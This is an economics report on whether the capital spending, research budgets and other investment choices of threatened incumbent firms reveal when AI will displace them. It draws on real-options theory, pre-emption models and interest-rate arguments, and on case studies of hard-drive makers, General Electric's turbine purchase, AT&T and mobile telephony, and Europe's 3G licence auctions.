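# What the Investment Choices of Threatened Firms Reveal About When AI Will Displace Them

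## Why might a firm's spending say anything about when AI will displace it?

Generative AI, meaning software that writes text and code or holds a spoken conversation, may replace products that established companies now sell, but those companies still have to decide what to build in the meantime. Consider a hypothetical company that answers telephone calls for banks and is deciding whether to spend $100 million on a new call centre. The building pays for itself only if it stays busy for most of ten years. If AI systems are answering most of those calls by year four, the building will be largely empty before it has paid for itself. Whoever approves the spending therefore takes a position on when AI will reach that line of business, even if nobody has written down a date.

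Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want or believe from their choices. An outsider who hears about the call centre can try to infer the managers' beliefs this way. It is harder to determine how much the outsider can learn about those beliefs, and it helps to specify exactly what the managers are forecasting.

### Ability and lost business are different forecasts

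The call-centre company is an incumbent, a firm already earning profits from a product or technology that a newer one may replace. An incumbent is displaced when it loses a large, stated share of its revenue in a product line to a new technology. The forecaster has to state the share, such as half of call-handling revenue, because a prediction that AI will "disrupt" call centres is too vague to turn out false. Displacement is separate from job losses, because the company could run AI itself, lay off most of its staff and keep every customer.

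A capability timeline forecasts when AI will be able to do a task, while a displacement timeline forecasts when firms will lose business to it. Suppose that in 2027 an AI system can handle a bank's calls as well as a trained person. The bank's contract with its call-centre company runs to the end of 2028. Its regulator then wants a year of records showing that the system identifies callers correctly. Connecting the system to the bank's old account software takes another year, and the bank's executives, who do not yet trust it with complaints, give it only a tenth of the calls at first. The call-centre company loses half its revenue in 2031. The capability forecast of 2027 was right, but anyone who used it to plan when the company would need fewer buildings was four years too early.

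Displacement can also come before AI does the work as well as the firm does. Customers sometimes accept a worse product that costs a tenth as much, and a bank that expects good AI next year may refuse to sign a long contract this year. Whether displacement comes before or after AI matches the firm's work, managers care about when it happens. A company that builds a call centre in 2026 may therefore agree with the most aggressive forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but expect banks to be slow to adopt it.

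### How long a decision binds the firm

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, machines and data centres. It usually commits a firm for longer than other spending does, because a half-used call centre is hard to sell for what it cost. Long leases commit a firm in much the same way. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use Microsoft's filings to show that the value of leases it had signed but not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates as late as fiscal 2031.

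Research and development (R&D) is a looser commitment. A project may need several years to produce anything, but because much of the spending is on salaries, managers can stop it within months if they pay severance and abandon the work. A product roadmap, the dated plan of what a firm intends to release, typically looks one to three years ahead and is easy to change unless the firm has promised a feature to a customer. In general, the longer a commitment lasts and the harder it is to reverse, the more a wrong forecast costs the firm, and the more seriously an outsider can take the forecast behind it.

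Capital spending leaves out much of what firms do about AI, though. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) suggests that most large American companies use AI through cloud platforms or APIs (connections that let one company's software call on another's), so their adoption is largely disconnected from their capital spending. A publisher worried about AI might change its whole strategy without buying a building. Still, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) found that capital spending grew faster at firms whose share prices moved more closely with AI.

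### What managers can see

The best argument for watching incumbents is that they have information nobody else has. Outsiders can see a call-centre company's quarterly revenue, but the company also knows which banks asked to renew for one year instead of the usual three, and which mentioned an AI supplier when negotiating price. It knows its churn, the share of customers who leave in a given period, and which clients they were. It has probably tried AI on its own calls too, so it knows what fraction the system resolves and how often it makes up an answer. All of this bears directly on displacement, and much of it arrives before revenue changes, because clients keep paying until their contracts end.

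Managers also risk their company's money when they act on a forecast. If they are wrong about 2031, the company loses most of $100 million, whereas a respondent to an expert survey loses nothing for the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the investment of large technology firms as an implicit forecast for this reason, which it calls "skin in the game".

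Wachter and Wachter use this idea to estimate how much more productive the AI sector must become to justify the investment of five companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle). Their capital expenditure was $381 billion in 2025, and company guidance and analysts' estimates put the 2026 figure at about $755 billion. If these companies maximise their value and the last dollar they invest just breaks even, the sector's productivity must rise by a factor of roughly 2.7 to justify the investment projected through 2027. These five mostly sell AI computing and have less to fear from AI than a call centre does, but an outsider could use similar reasoning to estimate how soon the threat would have to arrive before an incumbent's new building was no longer worth its price.

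### What else could explain the spending

The calculation assumes that managers have useful information about when AI will displace their firm, and they may not. Managers who know telephone support well may know little about AI, and may have picked up their views from the same newspapers and salesmen as everyone else. Their private information is also least useful for long-term investments. They can learn about this year's AI and next year's revenue from renewals and internal trials, but whether a ten-year building is worth its cost depends on systems that nobody has built yet.

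Spending can also reflect motives unrelated to when a firm expects AI to displace it. An executive two years from retirement may not care what happens in four years. A chief executive may announce an AI programme because shareholders want to hear about one. Rivalry can also push spending far above what any forecast would justify. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans and Chatbots* (2026) sets out a model in which firms put as much as they can into their AI systems just to stay ahead of competitors, and most of them waste the money. Spending in such a contest still implies that firms think the payoff is large, but it implies much less about when they expect it.

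*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives two more reasons to doubt that the technology giants' spending is good evidence about timelines. The biggest spenders are often the companies making the boldest claims about timelines, so their claims and budgets are not independent evidence. And a handful of cash-rich firms with few comparably attractive investments may spend heavily whatever they believe. Even if the technology turns out to be real, that would not prove that its backers judged it well. In the model in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026), optimistic beliefs raise valuations and investment, and the economy keeps the extra capital even after the valuations correct.

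Outsiders can misread a decision as well. Ftrain's essay *The Prophets and the Giants* contrasted Microsoft's behaviour with *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Microsoft had just halted early-stage data-centre projects in central Ohio, and the essay treated this as a forecast from a well-informed company. That reading was reasonable at the time, but the halted projects proved a poor guide to Microsoft's overall plans, let alone to the future of AI. The company's capital expenditure was $65 billion in fiscal 2025, and the analysts' estimate for 2026 that Wachter and Wachter use is about $175 billion.

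### Two pieces of arithmetic

The displacement hazard, written h, is the chance per year that displacement happens, given that it has not happened yet. If h stays constant, the probability that the incumbent still has its business after t years is

e^(−ht)

and the median time to displacement, the point by which displacement is as likely as not to have happened, is ln 2 / h, or about 0.69 / h. Suppose the call-centre managers put h at 0.10. The chance of getting through four years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. The chance of getting through all ten is e^(−1), or 37 percent, and the median is 6.9 years. So a hazard that sounds modest as an annual figure makes a ten-year building look quite risky. Every such project has some hazard at which it would just break even, and managers who approve it are acting as if the true figure is lower.

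A constant hazard is a simplification, and for AI probably a poor one: the hazard may sit near zero while contracts run and then jump. It does make claims comparable. Wachter and Wachter, for instance, infer from stock-market valuations a chance of roughly 4 percent a year, after 2030, of a further large jump in AI productivity. That corresponds to a median wait of about 17 years. (It is the hazard of a technological jump, and a given firm might lose its customers well before or after one.)

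The likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should shift an opinion. It is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose managers who expect displacement within five years would cancel the company's call centre 60 percent of the time, and managers who don't expect it would cancel 30 percent of the time, because of interest rates or a lost client. If the company cancels, the ratio is 2. An outsider who thought there was a 25 percent chance that the managers expected displacement within five years (odds of 1 to 3) should move to odds of 2 to 3, or 40 percent.

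That conclusion is about what the managers believe. The outsider presumably wants to know whether displacement will happen, and a cancellation is evidence of that only to the extent that managers can foresee it. If managers come to expect displacement 70 percent of the time when it is coming within five years and 40 percent of the time when it is not, the probability of a cancellation is 51 percent in the first case and 42 percent in the second. The managers' mediocre foresight therefore lowers the ratio from 2 to about 1.2, which makes the evidence much weaker.

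Copying misleads the outsider when they combine evidence from several firms. Ten independent cancellations with a ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 1,024, which is overwhelming evidence. But if nine of the firms merely copied the tenth, the combined ratio is still 2.

### "Markets do not expect AI soon"

Investors make a similar commitment when they buy a thirty-year bond. In a well-known argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish infer investors' expectations about AI from real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. People have little reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer soon or to kill them, and less saving pushes real rates up. Because 30- to 50-year real rates were low, the economists concluded that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets are badly underestimating it.

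In the terms above, low rates are the observation, and the argument depends on a large likelihood ratio, meaning that low rates would be very surprising if investors expected an AI transformation. Basil Halperin qualified the argument in a March 2026 interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The 30-year real rate was then 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. Halperin thought this counted against economic growth of around 30 percent a year arriving soon, but said that growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect from interest rates. He also noted that people in San Francisco were betting tens of billions of dollars on the opposite view.

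However, low rates would be more surprising in some models than in others. In Wachter and Wachter's calibration, expected long-run growth is about 7 percent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point because people facing that much uncertainty also want safe assets. If that is right, low rates are weak evidence against a large boom, though they may still be evidence against the 30 percent case.

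Rates then rose, but AI was not the only possible explanation. By early October 2026 the ten-year US Treasury yield had reached 5.34 percent, its highest since 2002. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and some 70 percent of that fifth to expected productivity, according to *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026). Most of a panel of finance experts agreed that worsening government finances had contributed substantially (Clark Center Forum, *What is Driving Up Yields?*, 2026). Two market scares a few weeks apart did not settle the question. The ten-year yield fell during an AI scare in October, despite unexpectedly high inflation figures (Yardeni, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, 2026). An AI sell-off in November left long-term yields essentially unchanged, and Brooks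 (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blamed government deficits for how high they were.

Economists disagree about whether news of AI progress raises or lowers long-term interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 dates on which leading laboratories released major models and found that long-term yields fell around them, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. In their simplest model, this would mean that investors came to expect slower consumption growth, or a smaller chance of catastrophe or extreme abundance. But yields could also fall while growth expectations rise, if the gains go to wealthy households that save most of them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which built on an earlier version of their paper, found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models,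 which anyone can download, and that the combined effect of open and closed releases was hard to distinguish from zero.

A company's budget is also hard to interpret because expecting AI soon could push spending either way. Call-centre managers who became convinced that AI was three years away might cancel a planned building and take out what cash they could, or they might double their spending to sell their own AI service before someone else does. Until an outsider knows which of these a well-informed firm would choose, they can't tell whether a rise or fall in its budget is evidence that AI will displace it soon, or how strong that evidence is.

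## What would a well-informed incumbent do if it saw the threat coming?

Suppose the call-centre managers know that AI will be able to handle most of their calls within a few years. Their most profitable response depends on what the company earns now, what its rivals can do and how precisely the managers can predict when AI will reach that point.

### The new product competes with the old one

A company that already makes money from a product has less to gain from replacing it than an entrant does, as Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962. For example, an incumbent that earns 100 a year from its old product and could earn 120 from a new one gains only 20 by launching it, because the old profits end. An entrant gains the full 120. If developing the product costs the equivalent of 50 a year, the entrant goes ahead and the incumbent doesn't, even though they agree on what the product is worth. Economists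 call this weaker motive the replacement effect, and the usual example is Kodak, which had film profits to lose from digital cameras.

Arrow compared a monopolist that nobody could challenge with an inventor in a competitive industry, and he considered an invention that made an existing product cheaper to produce. Gilbert's survey of this research, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), explains that the result is less certain for new products, because an incumbent can often sell both the old product and the new one. A call-centre company might use AI for balance enquiries and charge extra for a person. If the two services together earned 150 a year, the company would gain 50 rather than 20. The case for the replacement effect is strongest when the new product makes the old one obsolete.

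Gilbert defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm earns if it invests minus the profit it earns if it doesn't. Arrow's monopolist keeps its 100 if it does nothing, but the call-centre company wouldn't, because somebody else would sell AI to its banks. If doing nothing would leave the company with 30, the new product is worth 90 to it. So the replacement effect discourages managers from investing when they think their old profits are safe, and it weakens as they come to expect displacement.

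### Paying to keep a rival out

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that an incumbent may have more reason than an entrant to invest in a new technology. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 as a monopolist and would still earn 100 if it owned the new technology. If an entrant gets the technology, the two firms compete and earn 40 each. The entrant will pay up to 40 for it. The incumbent stands to lose 60, so it will pay up to 60 and win the bidding.

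The incumbent can outbid its rival because competition lowers prices, so two competitors earn 80 between them while a monopolist earns 100. Economists use the term "pre-emption" for investing early to stop a rival from taking the market. In this example, the purchase would be profitable even if the incumbent never used the technology.

The argument needs some demanding conditions, which Gilbert lists. Whoever spends most must be nearly certain to win the patent, and the patent must close off every other way into the market. The incumbent must face no existing competition. The entrant must also be unable to sell the patent once it has won. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected to that last condition. If firms can trade patents, the company that is best at research wins the race, and the two then have an obvious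 deal to make, since the technology is worth 60 to the incumbent and 40 to the entrant. An incumbent that foresaw this might cut its research budget and save up for an acquisition. (Salant thought it just as likely that the entrant would buy out the incumbent.)

The call-centre company would struggle to pre-empt its rivals. No single patent covers answering the telephone with AI, and if the company bought one start-up, the banks it serves could go to the next. Once one rival enters the market, the company has only 40 left to protect, so paying 60 to keep out the first of five likely entrants would be a poor use of money. A company such as Alphabet, which depends on search advertising and also builds AI models, has a better chance of pre-empting rivals.

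### When nobody can be sure of winning

Jennifer Reinganum replied to Gilbert and Newbery in 1983 with a model in which discovery arrives at random, like displacement under a constant hazard. More research raises the rate of discovery but never guarantees success. An incumbent that speeds up its own research therefore also brings forward the end of profits it might otherwise have kept for years.

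A simplified one-year version shows how much this matters. The new product is worth 120 to whoever gets it, and it makes the old product worthless. The incumbent thinks there is a probability q that a rival will get it this year. If the incumbent does nothing, it expects to earn 100(1 − q), so getting the new product first is worth

120 − 100(1 − q) = 20 + 100q

to the incumbent, and 120 to the entrant. At q = 5 percent, the incumbent's gain is 25. At 50 percent it is 70. The incumbent has as much reason to invest as the entrant only when the rival is certain to succeed.

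Economists call an innovation drastic when the old technology puts no limit on what the innovation's owner can charge. The innovation in the pre-emption example was not drastic, because the incumbent could still earn 40 after the entrant arrived. Blocking the rival is worth 60q to the incumbent, and the entrant will pay 40, so the incumbent has the stronger motive only if q is above two-thirds. The two models therefore disagree because they make different assumptions about whether the new product would wipe out the old one and how likely a rival is to succeed if the incumbent leaves it alone. Gilbert reports numerical examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate when discovery is uncertain but the old technology is a close substitute for the new one.

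Both expressions rise with q, so in this setting an outsider who sees an incumbent raise its spending on the new technology can infer that it has probably become more worried about its rivals. But research experience can weaken this connection. If past research makes success more likely, a firm that is well ahead may be able to spend little and rely on what it already knows while others spend heavily to catch up. Similarly, *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three studies in which firms that were behind had a stronger incentive to innovate than firms defending a position. So a firm with a modest research budget might see no threat, or it might see the threat clearly and think it is winning.

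### Waiting to find out

So far we have assumed that managers must decide now, but they can often wait. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, starts from the fact that, for most investments, a firm can't get its money back afterwards but can usually delay. The main consequence, which he and Avinash Dixit later developed in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), is that starting a project today can be a mistake even if the project is worth more than it costs.

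If the company builds the $100 million call centre now, it will earn $20 million in the first year. By the end of that year, the managers will know whether the banks are moving to AI. The building will earn a further $150 million over its life if the banks stay, or $30 million if they leave. The managers think the two outcomes are equally likely. These figures ignore interest.

- Building now brings in 20 plus the average of 150 and 30, which is 110. After paying 100, the company expects to gain $10 million.
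- Waiting a year means giving up the first 20. The company then builds only if the banks stay, and gains 50. Since that happens half the time, it expects to gain $25 million.

The $15 million difference is the option value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by delaying an irreversible investment until it knows more. Here, the gain comes from avoiding the cost of a call centre that would have sat empty.

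Now suppose the managers are more confident, and expect the building to earn either 95 or 85 after the first year. The average is still 90 and building now still gains $10 million, but waiting gains nothing, because next year the building would not be worth its cost in either case. These managers should build immediately, while the first managers should wait, despite having the same average forecast. So a postponed building may be a sign that managers are unsure when AI will arrive, without being a sign that they expect it soon. I suspect confusing the two is the easiest mistake to make when interpreting a cancelled project.

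Rivals make waiting less valuable. Suppose another company might sign the banks while the managers wait. Waiting is then worth $25 million multiplied by the chance that nobody else does, so investing now is better once the risk of losing the banks passes 60 percent. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* treats a rival whose entry the firm expects as a steady cost of delay, and one that may arrive at random as a risk of a sudden fall in profit. Both are reasons to invest earlier. In *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information*, Hsu and Lambrecht modelled an incumbent that doesn't know its challenger's cost of investing. They found that even a small probability of losing the race gives the incumbent reason to invest at the point where it barely breaks even.

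Competition doesn't always hurry firms, however. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) found two kinds of outcome when two firms could start competing research projects. In one, a firm goes first and competition reduces the value of waiting. In the other, both firms wait longer than a single firm would.

An incumbent may also wait because it can learn how good a new product is only by watching it sell (Jaske, 2023). In the model in *Disruptive Timing*, an entrant can delay or prevent the incumbent's response by choosing when to enter.

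### Running the old business for cash

Some incumbents can neither block the new technology nor make money by adopting it. Their best course may be harvesting, which means cutting investment in a declining business while taking out its cash. The call-centre company would cancel the building, stop buying equipment that will outlast its contracts, and keep serving the banks until they leave. Its profits might well rise for a few years because costs would fall before revenue did, so its earnings alone would make it look healthy.

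How long a firm harvests depends on who else is still in the market. In 1985, Pankaj Ghemawat and Barry Nalebuff asked which firm leaves a shrinking industry first if each must either run at full size or shut down. Suppose one company has 2,000 seats and its rival has 1,000, with equal costs per seat. The market can profitably fill 3,000 seats this year and 500 fewer each year after that. From next year, both lose money for as long as both stay. Alone, the large company could last until the market fell below 2,000 seats, and the small one until it fell below 1,000, two years later. The small company can therefore outlast the large one, provided its later profits cover its losses. Knowing this, the large company does best to leave as soon as the losses start.

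The large company in this example closes when it could still have made money alone, while the small one stays open in an industry it expects to vanish, even though both have the same forecast. A big enough cost advantage would let the larger firm outlast the smaller one. In a 1990 paper, Ghemawat and Nalebuff modeled firms that can shrink gradually and found that the larger firm cuts capacity first, until it is the size of its rival. An outsider comparing two firms' closures therefore needs to know their sizes and costs before inferring that one was more worried about the future.

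### Improving the old technology

According to a popular claim called the sailing ship effect, a threatened technology improves rapidly, as sailing ships supposedly did in the nineteenth century in response to steam. If this were generally true, a jump in research on an old product would be a sign that its makers had seen a threat coming.

History gives little support to the idea that incumbents improve an old technology because a new one threatens it. John Howells re-examined the standard examples in 2002 and argued that this effect is much rarer than people suppose, since firms often had other reasons to improve the old technology, including ordinary competition with each other. Sandro Mendonça argued in 2013 that the effect doesn't even fit sailing ships, whose important improvements mostly came before steam was a serious competitor. Some incumbents surely do improve an old product because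 they feel threatened, but the improvement alone is weak evidence that they feel that way.

In 2010, Ron Adner and Daniel Snow described a less ambitious response, which is to retreat to the customers who still prefer the old technology. The call-centre company might give up balance enquiries and specialise in fraud and bereavement, where callers want a person. Its total budget would fall, but it would spend more on training each employee. Its average revenue per call would also rise, because it no longer handled the lower-revenue calls. From outside, a company that had only shrunk could look a lot like one going through the burst of improvement in the sailing ship story.

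### What delayed the hard-drive makers

Hard disk drives are good for measuring these motives because the technology changed quickly and visibly. Manufacturers moved from disks 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches. Only about half of the incumbents ever made the next size, and those that did were roughly two years behind the entrants. The others gradually disappeared along with the old product.

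Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the change from 5.25- to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998. He used 259 yearly observations of individual firms from *DISK/TREND Reports*, an industry yearbook. He first estimated how readily buyers would substitute new drives for old ones, which determines how much an incumbent's new product would cannibalise its old one. He then inferred production costs and used them to calculate the profit each kind of firm would earn against any number of competitors.

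The last step used the firms' own choices. Each year an incumbent could leave the industry, carry on with the old drive, or pay a one-off cost to add the new one. A potential entrant could pay to enter or give up. Igami couldn't observe the one-off costs, so he searched for the values that made the firms' actual decisions most probable. This is revealed preference again, but he inferred costs and had to assume what the firms believed.

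The model let him remove one motive at a time and see how the gap between incumbents and entrants changed. He measured the gap as the share of entrants that had adopted the new drive minus the share of incumbents that had, averaged over the first half of the period. In the full model, the gap was 10.32 percentage points.

He removed cannibalisation by splitting every incumbent into two independent firms, one making old drives and one free to develop new ones. The gap fell by 49 percent, to 5.27 points, although the draft gives cannibalisation's share as 51 percent and the published version (Igami 2017) gives it as 57 percent or more. He then removed pre-emption by making firms ignore their own influence on rivals' decisions. The gap widened to 16.45 points, so fear of rivals had evidently been making the incumbents move sooner.

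More surprisingly, incumbents were late despite a large cost advantage, which counts against the common explanation that slow incumbents are large, old and bad at change. The model put the one-off cost at 1.99 for incumbents and 4.60 for entrants, in its own units, and when Igami set both to 3.30, the gap grew to 51.73 points. The comparison somewhat overstates the incumbents' advantage, because the entrants' figure includes the cost of getting into the business, and entrants could recover about 4.00 of it by selling up. Entrants may still have been better at developing the drives themselves. Igami also couldn't calculate standard errors for these costs, so it is hard to say how precise they are.

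Timing matters most when inferring forecasts from spending. In the model, an incumbent's chance of adopting the new drive rose to 37 percent a year around 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were already making 3.5-inch drives, and it wouldn't pay for another to join them. Incumbents that hadn't yet adopted stopped trying, even though everyone in the model knew that the old drive was finished. An outsider would have been wrong to conclude from their inaction that they expected the old drive to last.

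Igami assumed that firms knew the change was coming and foresaw demand and costs perfectly. He notes that differing beliefs about the new drives could matter but that his data couldn't show them. He therefore found that real managers could have foreseen the change perfectly and still behaved much as they did, not that they actually foresaw it. The assumption also fits hard drives, where the whole industry shared a view of which sizes were coming next, better than it would fit AI.

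### Matching beliefs to budgets

Most of these differences don't show up in a firm's total budget. An incumbent that sees no threat and one that has given up may both spend nothing on AI, but the first will go on building call centres and the second won't. It helps to look separately at spending on the old business and on the new technology, and to ask whether the firm could realistically adopt the technology or keep rivals out.

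| What the incumbent believes | Main motive | Spending on the old business | Spending on the new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are unlikely to succeed soon | Replacement effect | Continues as normal | Low |
| A rival will succeed unless the incumbent moves first, and moving first would work | Pre-emption | Continues while the market is safe | High and early, perhaps on patents or acquisitions |
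| The threat may be near or distant, and news will come soon | Option value of waiting | Postpones large projects | Small trials |
| The date is uncertain, but rivals could take the customers meanwhile | Fear of losing the market | Depends on how long the assets last | Usually earlier, even at close to break-even |
| Displacement is coming and adopting the technology won't pay | Harvesting | Falls to basic maintenance, then closure | Little or none |
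| Most customers will leave, but some will still want the old product | Retreat to a niche | Falls overall, rises for the remaining customers | Low |

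## When did incumbents misjudge the threat, and did their spending show it?

Igami's hard-drive makers foresaw the change perfectly because he assumed that they did. Real managers often get the date wrong, and an outsider who infers their beliefs correctly from their spending will then get it wrong too. General Electric and AT&T have a reputation for seeing change too late, and Europe's telephone companies and the carmakers for expecting it too soon. For each we can compare the date an outsider could have inferred with what happened. (These cases are famous because they went badly, so they can't tell us how often incumbents are wrong. That takes studies across many firms.)

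### General Electric buys more turbines

In 2014 General Electric (GE), a leading maker of gas turbines for power stations, offered to buy the power business of its French rival Alstom. The deal closed in November 2015. Power Magazine's *Financial and Gas Turbine Blade Troubles Plague GE Power* gives the price as $10.1 billion, while *General Electric Misread the Energy Transition* (Buckley, Hipple and Sanzillo, 2019) gives $13.7 billion, which includes Alstom's stakes in three joint ventures. A gas turbine lasts about 25 years, and its maker earns much of the profit from servicing it, so the purchase made sense only if utilities kept buying and running turbines for a long time.

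GE's managers expected strong demand for new power plants. In 2015 they assumed that electricity generation would grow by 3 percent a year for a decade, while the International Energy Agency expected 2 percent. In March 2017 they told investors to expect orders for about 78 gigawatts of new plants a year through 2026. By the end of 2017 they had cut their forecast for 2017 to 40 gigawatts.

An outsider watching the purchase in late 2015 would have inferred that GE expected healthy demand until at least 2025. Demand collapsed in 2017, about eight years sooner. GE sold 102 gas turbines in 2017 and 42 in 2018, according to its *2018 Annual Report*, and its power division went from a profit of $4.2 billion in 2016 to a loss of $0.8 billion in 2018. GE also wrote off $22.0 billion of goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its separate assets.

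A mistake of one percentage point in a growth forecast sounds too small to do this much damage. But utilities buy new plants mainly to meet growth in demand. Ten years of 3 percent growth adds 34 percent to electricity generation, and ten years of 2 percent adds 22 percent. Suppose that new wind and solar farms supply 15 of those points in either case. Gas and everything else then have 19 points to share if GE is right and 7 if the agency is right, so the one-point mistake removes almost two-thirds of the market. (The 15 is invented, and the sum ignores the replacement of old plants.)

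The case counts against the idea that incumbents know best. GE said its equipment produced a third of the world's electricity, and it was also a leading maker of wind turbines, so it was very well placed to judge both technologies. It also had some warning. Buckley and colleagues found a footnote about "excess capacity in developed markets" in Alstom's 2014 annual report, which was published before the deal closed.

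But the $22 billion is a poor measure of how wrong the forecast was. In 2016 GE had raised the goodwill from the Alstom deal to $17.3 billion, citing unfavourable customer contracts, legal reserves and taxes. GE's managers blamed the later losses on overcapacity, efficiency and renewables, but also on badly run projects and falling market share. Buckley and colleagues put more weight on renewables, and they work for an institute whose mission is to speed up the move to sustainable energy.

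GE then made the opposite mistake and underestimated demand. Its 2018 report put the market for large gas turbines at 25 to 30 gigawatts a year for 2019 "and the foreseeable future", and the company expected to spend less on research. By the middle of 2026, GE Vernova, the energy company that GE spun off in 2024, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts, or about four years of orders for the entire market at the rate GE had forecast. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, with data centres among the customers. Demand had recovered within eight years of the 2018 write-down, so the write-down did not show that renewables had permanently displaced gas turbines.

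### AT&T and the missing forecast

The best-known story of an incumbent misjudging a threat is about AT&T and mobile phones. In the version in WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, AT&T hired the consultancy McKinsey in 1980. McKinsey predicted 900,000 American mobile subscribers by 2000, and AT&T decided that mobile had little future. The actual number was 109 million, and AT&T later had to buy its way back into the market.

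Other accounts disagree about who made the forecast and what it covered. The business professors Sheth and Sisodia, writing in the early 1990s, attributed the 900,000 to AT&T's Bell Laboratories and didn't mention consultants. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, an article in the newsletter So What?, attributes to McKinsey a forecast of the world market instead of the American one, and gives its source only as "McKinsey website". None of the three accounts identifies an original document, and no reliable source for the forecast has turned up. Sheth and Sisodia wrote closer to the time of the events, but the sourcing is still too weak for the number to show what AT&T believed.

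If somebody at AT&T did make that forecast, it was off by about 13 years. American cellular service began in October 1983 and passed a million subscribers in less than four years, according to the trade paper RCR Wireless, so by 1987 it had already reached the number predicted for 2000. Forecasts were still too low even when the boom was obvious. RCR Wireless' *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts* describes a report on the 1995 market that predicted 80 million users of cellular and similar services by 2000, about a quarter below the actual number.

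AT&T spent next to nothing on running mobile networks in 1984, mostly because of an antitrust settlement. In 1982 the company settled the case by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies, which took the cellular licences with them on 1 January 1984, less than three months after the first commercial service opened. An outsider might have taken the low spending as evidence that AT&T, which had invented cellular telephony, expected mobile networks to stay a niche until the end of the century. Low expectations may have played some part, since AT&T might have fought harder for the licences if its managers had expected 100 million customers.

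In 1994 AT&T bought McCaw Cellular, the largest American mobile operator, for about $11.5 billion. The purchase was a sign that AT&T believed in mobile telephony, but outsiders learned almost nothing new from it. More than 13 million Americans had already subscribed by then, and anyone who read the industry's own statistics had known for years that mobile was growing fast.

Incumbents can misjudge how fast a new technology will sell without misjudging when it will displace their existing business. A company that ignored mobile telephones in 1984 was wrong about how fast people would buy them, but the number of landlines in the United States kept rising until about 2000. If that company had predicted that mobile wouldn't take its customers before then, it would have been roughly right.

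Several other stories of this kind have the same problem. No one has found an original source for the 1876 memo in which Western Union supposedly dismissed the telephone, or for the remark, attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM, that the world needed about five computers. Such stories spread because they make the incumbent look foolish. Anyone who relies on collections of them will probably overestimate how often incumbents misjudge a threat.

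### Europe pays for 3G

Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were expected to offer internet access on a telephone, and in 2000 European governments began auctioning licences to run them. The British sale raised $35.4 billion and the German one $46.3 billion, according to the ITU's *Outcome of 3G mobile licence auctions*. European Sources Online reported that bankers expected the licences to cost western Europe's operators more than €150 billion, and the networks as much again. Klemperer (2001), the principal auction theorist advising the British government, counted the European auctions among the largest in history.

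By the reasoning at the start of this report, these purchases should have been excellent evidence, because the buyers couldn't undo them. A German licence cost about €8.4 billion. According to the law firm CMS, its owner could not sell it and had to return it without compensation if it became insolvent. An outsider in 2000 would have inferred that Europe's best-informed telephone companies expected large revenues from mobile data soon after the networks' planned opening around 2002.

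Write-downs began almost as soon as the 3G networks were due. In July 2002 Spain's Telefónica wrote off €4.8 billion and froze several of its European mobile subsidiaries, and its Finnish partner Sonera wrote off €4.2 billion, according to The Register's *Telefonica abandons Germany as 3G hopes collapse* (2002). The Dutch company KPN wrote down €9 billion of mobile assets, as Euromoney's *Kim Ignatius* noted. BT had spent more than £9 billion on British and German licences. Its spun-off mobile business, mmO2, no longer expected a return that would justify the money, according to Information Age's *Mm02 to write off £6bn over 3G*.

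Yet the operators were right that people would want the internet on their phones. When mmO2 announced a loss of £10.2 billion, 4NI reported that the market for 3G phones was still expected to appear, but much later than the licence buyers had assumed. Apple's first 3G iPhone went on sale in 2008, and mobile data became a mass business around then. A forecast based on the auctions would have been about six years too early.

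Managers who correctly predict that a technology will succeed can still lose money if it arrives six years late. Suppose an operator pays 100 for a licence that it expects to bring in profits worth 110 today. If all the profits arrive six years late and the discount rate is 10 percent a year, they are worth only 62, and the expected gain of 10 becomes a loss of 38. The real licences also ran for a fixed term, so the operators lost some years of profit by starting late.

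The prices also reflected rivalry, because existing operators were paying partly to protect their current profits, as the incumbent does in Gilbert and Newbery's model. All four British incumbents won licences.

The Swiss auction shows how much licence prices depended on competition. In December 2000 four bidders entered the auction for four Swiss licences and paid $121 million in total. That is about $17 per Swiss resident, compared with about $600 per British resident eight months earlier. Investors had become more pessimistic about telephone companies in the meantime, but that hardly explains a 35-fold difference. With nobody to outbid, the Swiss buyers didn't need to reveal what they thought a licence was worth, so the low price tells us little about their expectations. A high price in a contested auction is better evidence, because it at least shows that the winner thought the licence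 was worth that much.

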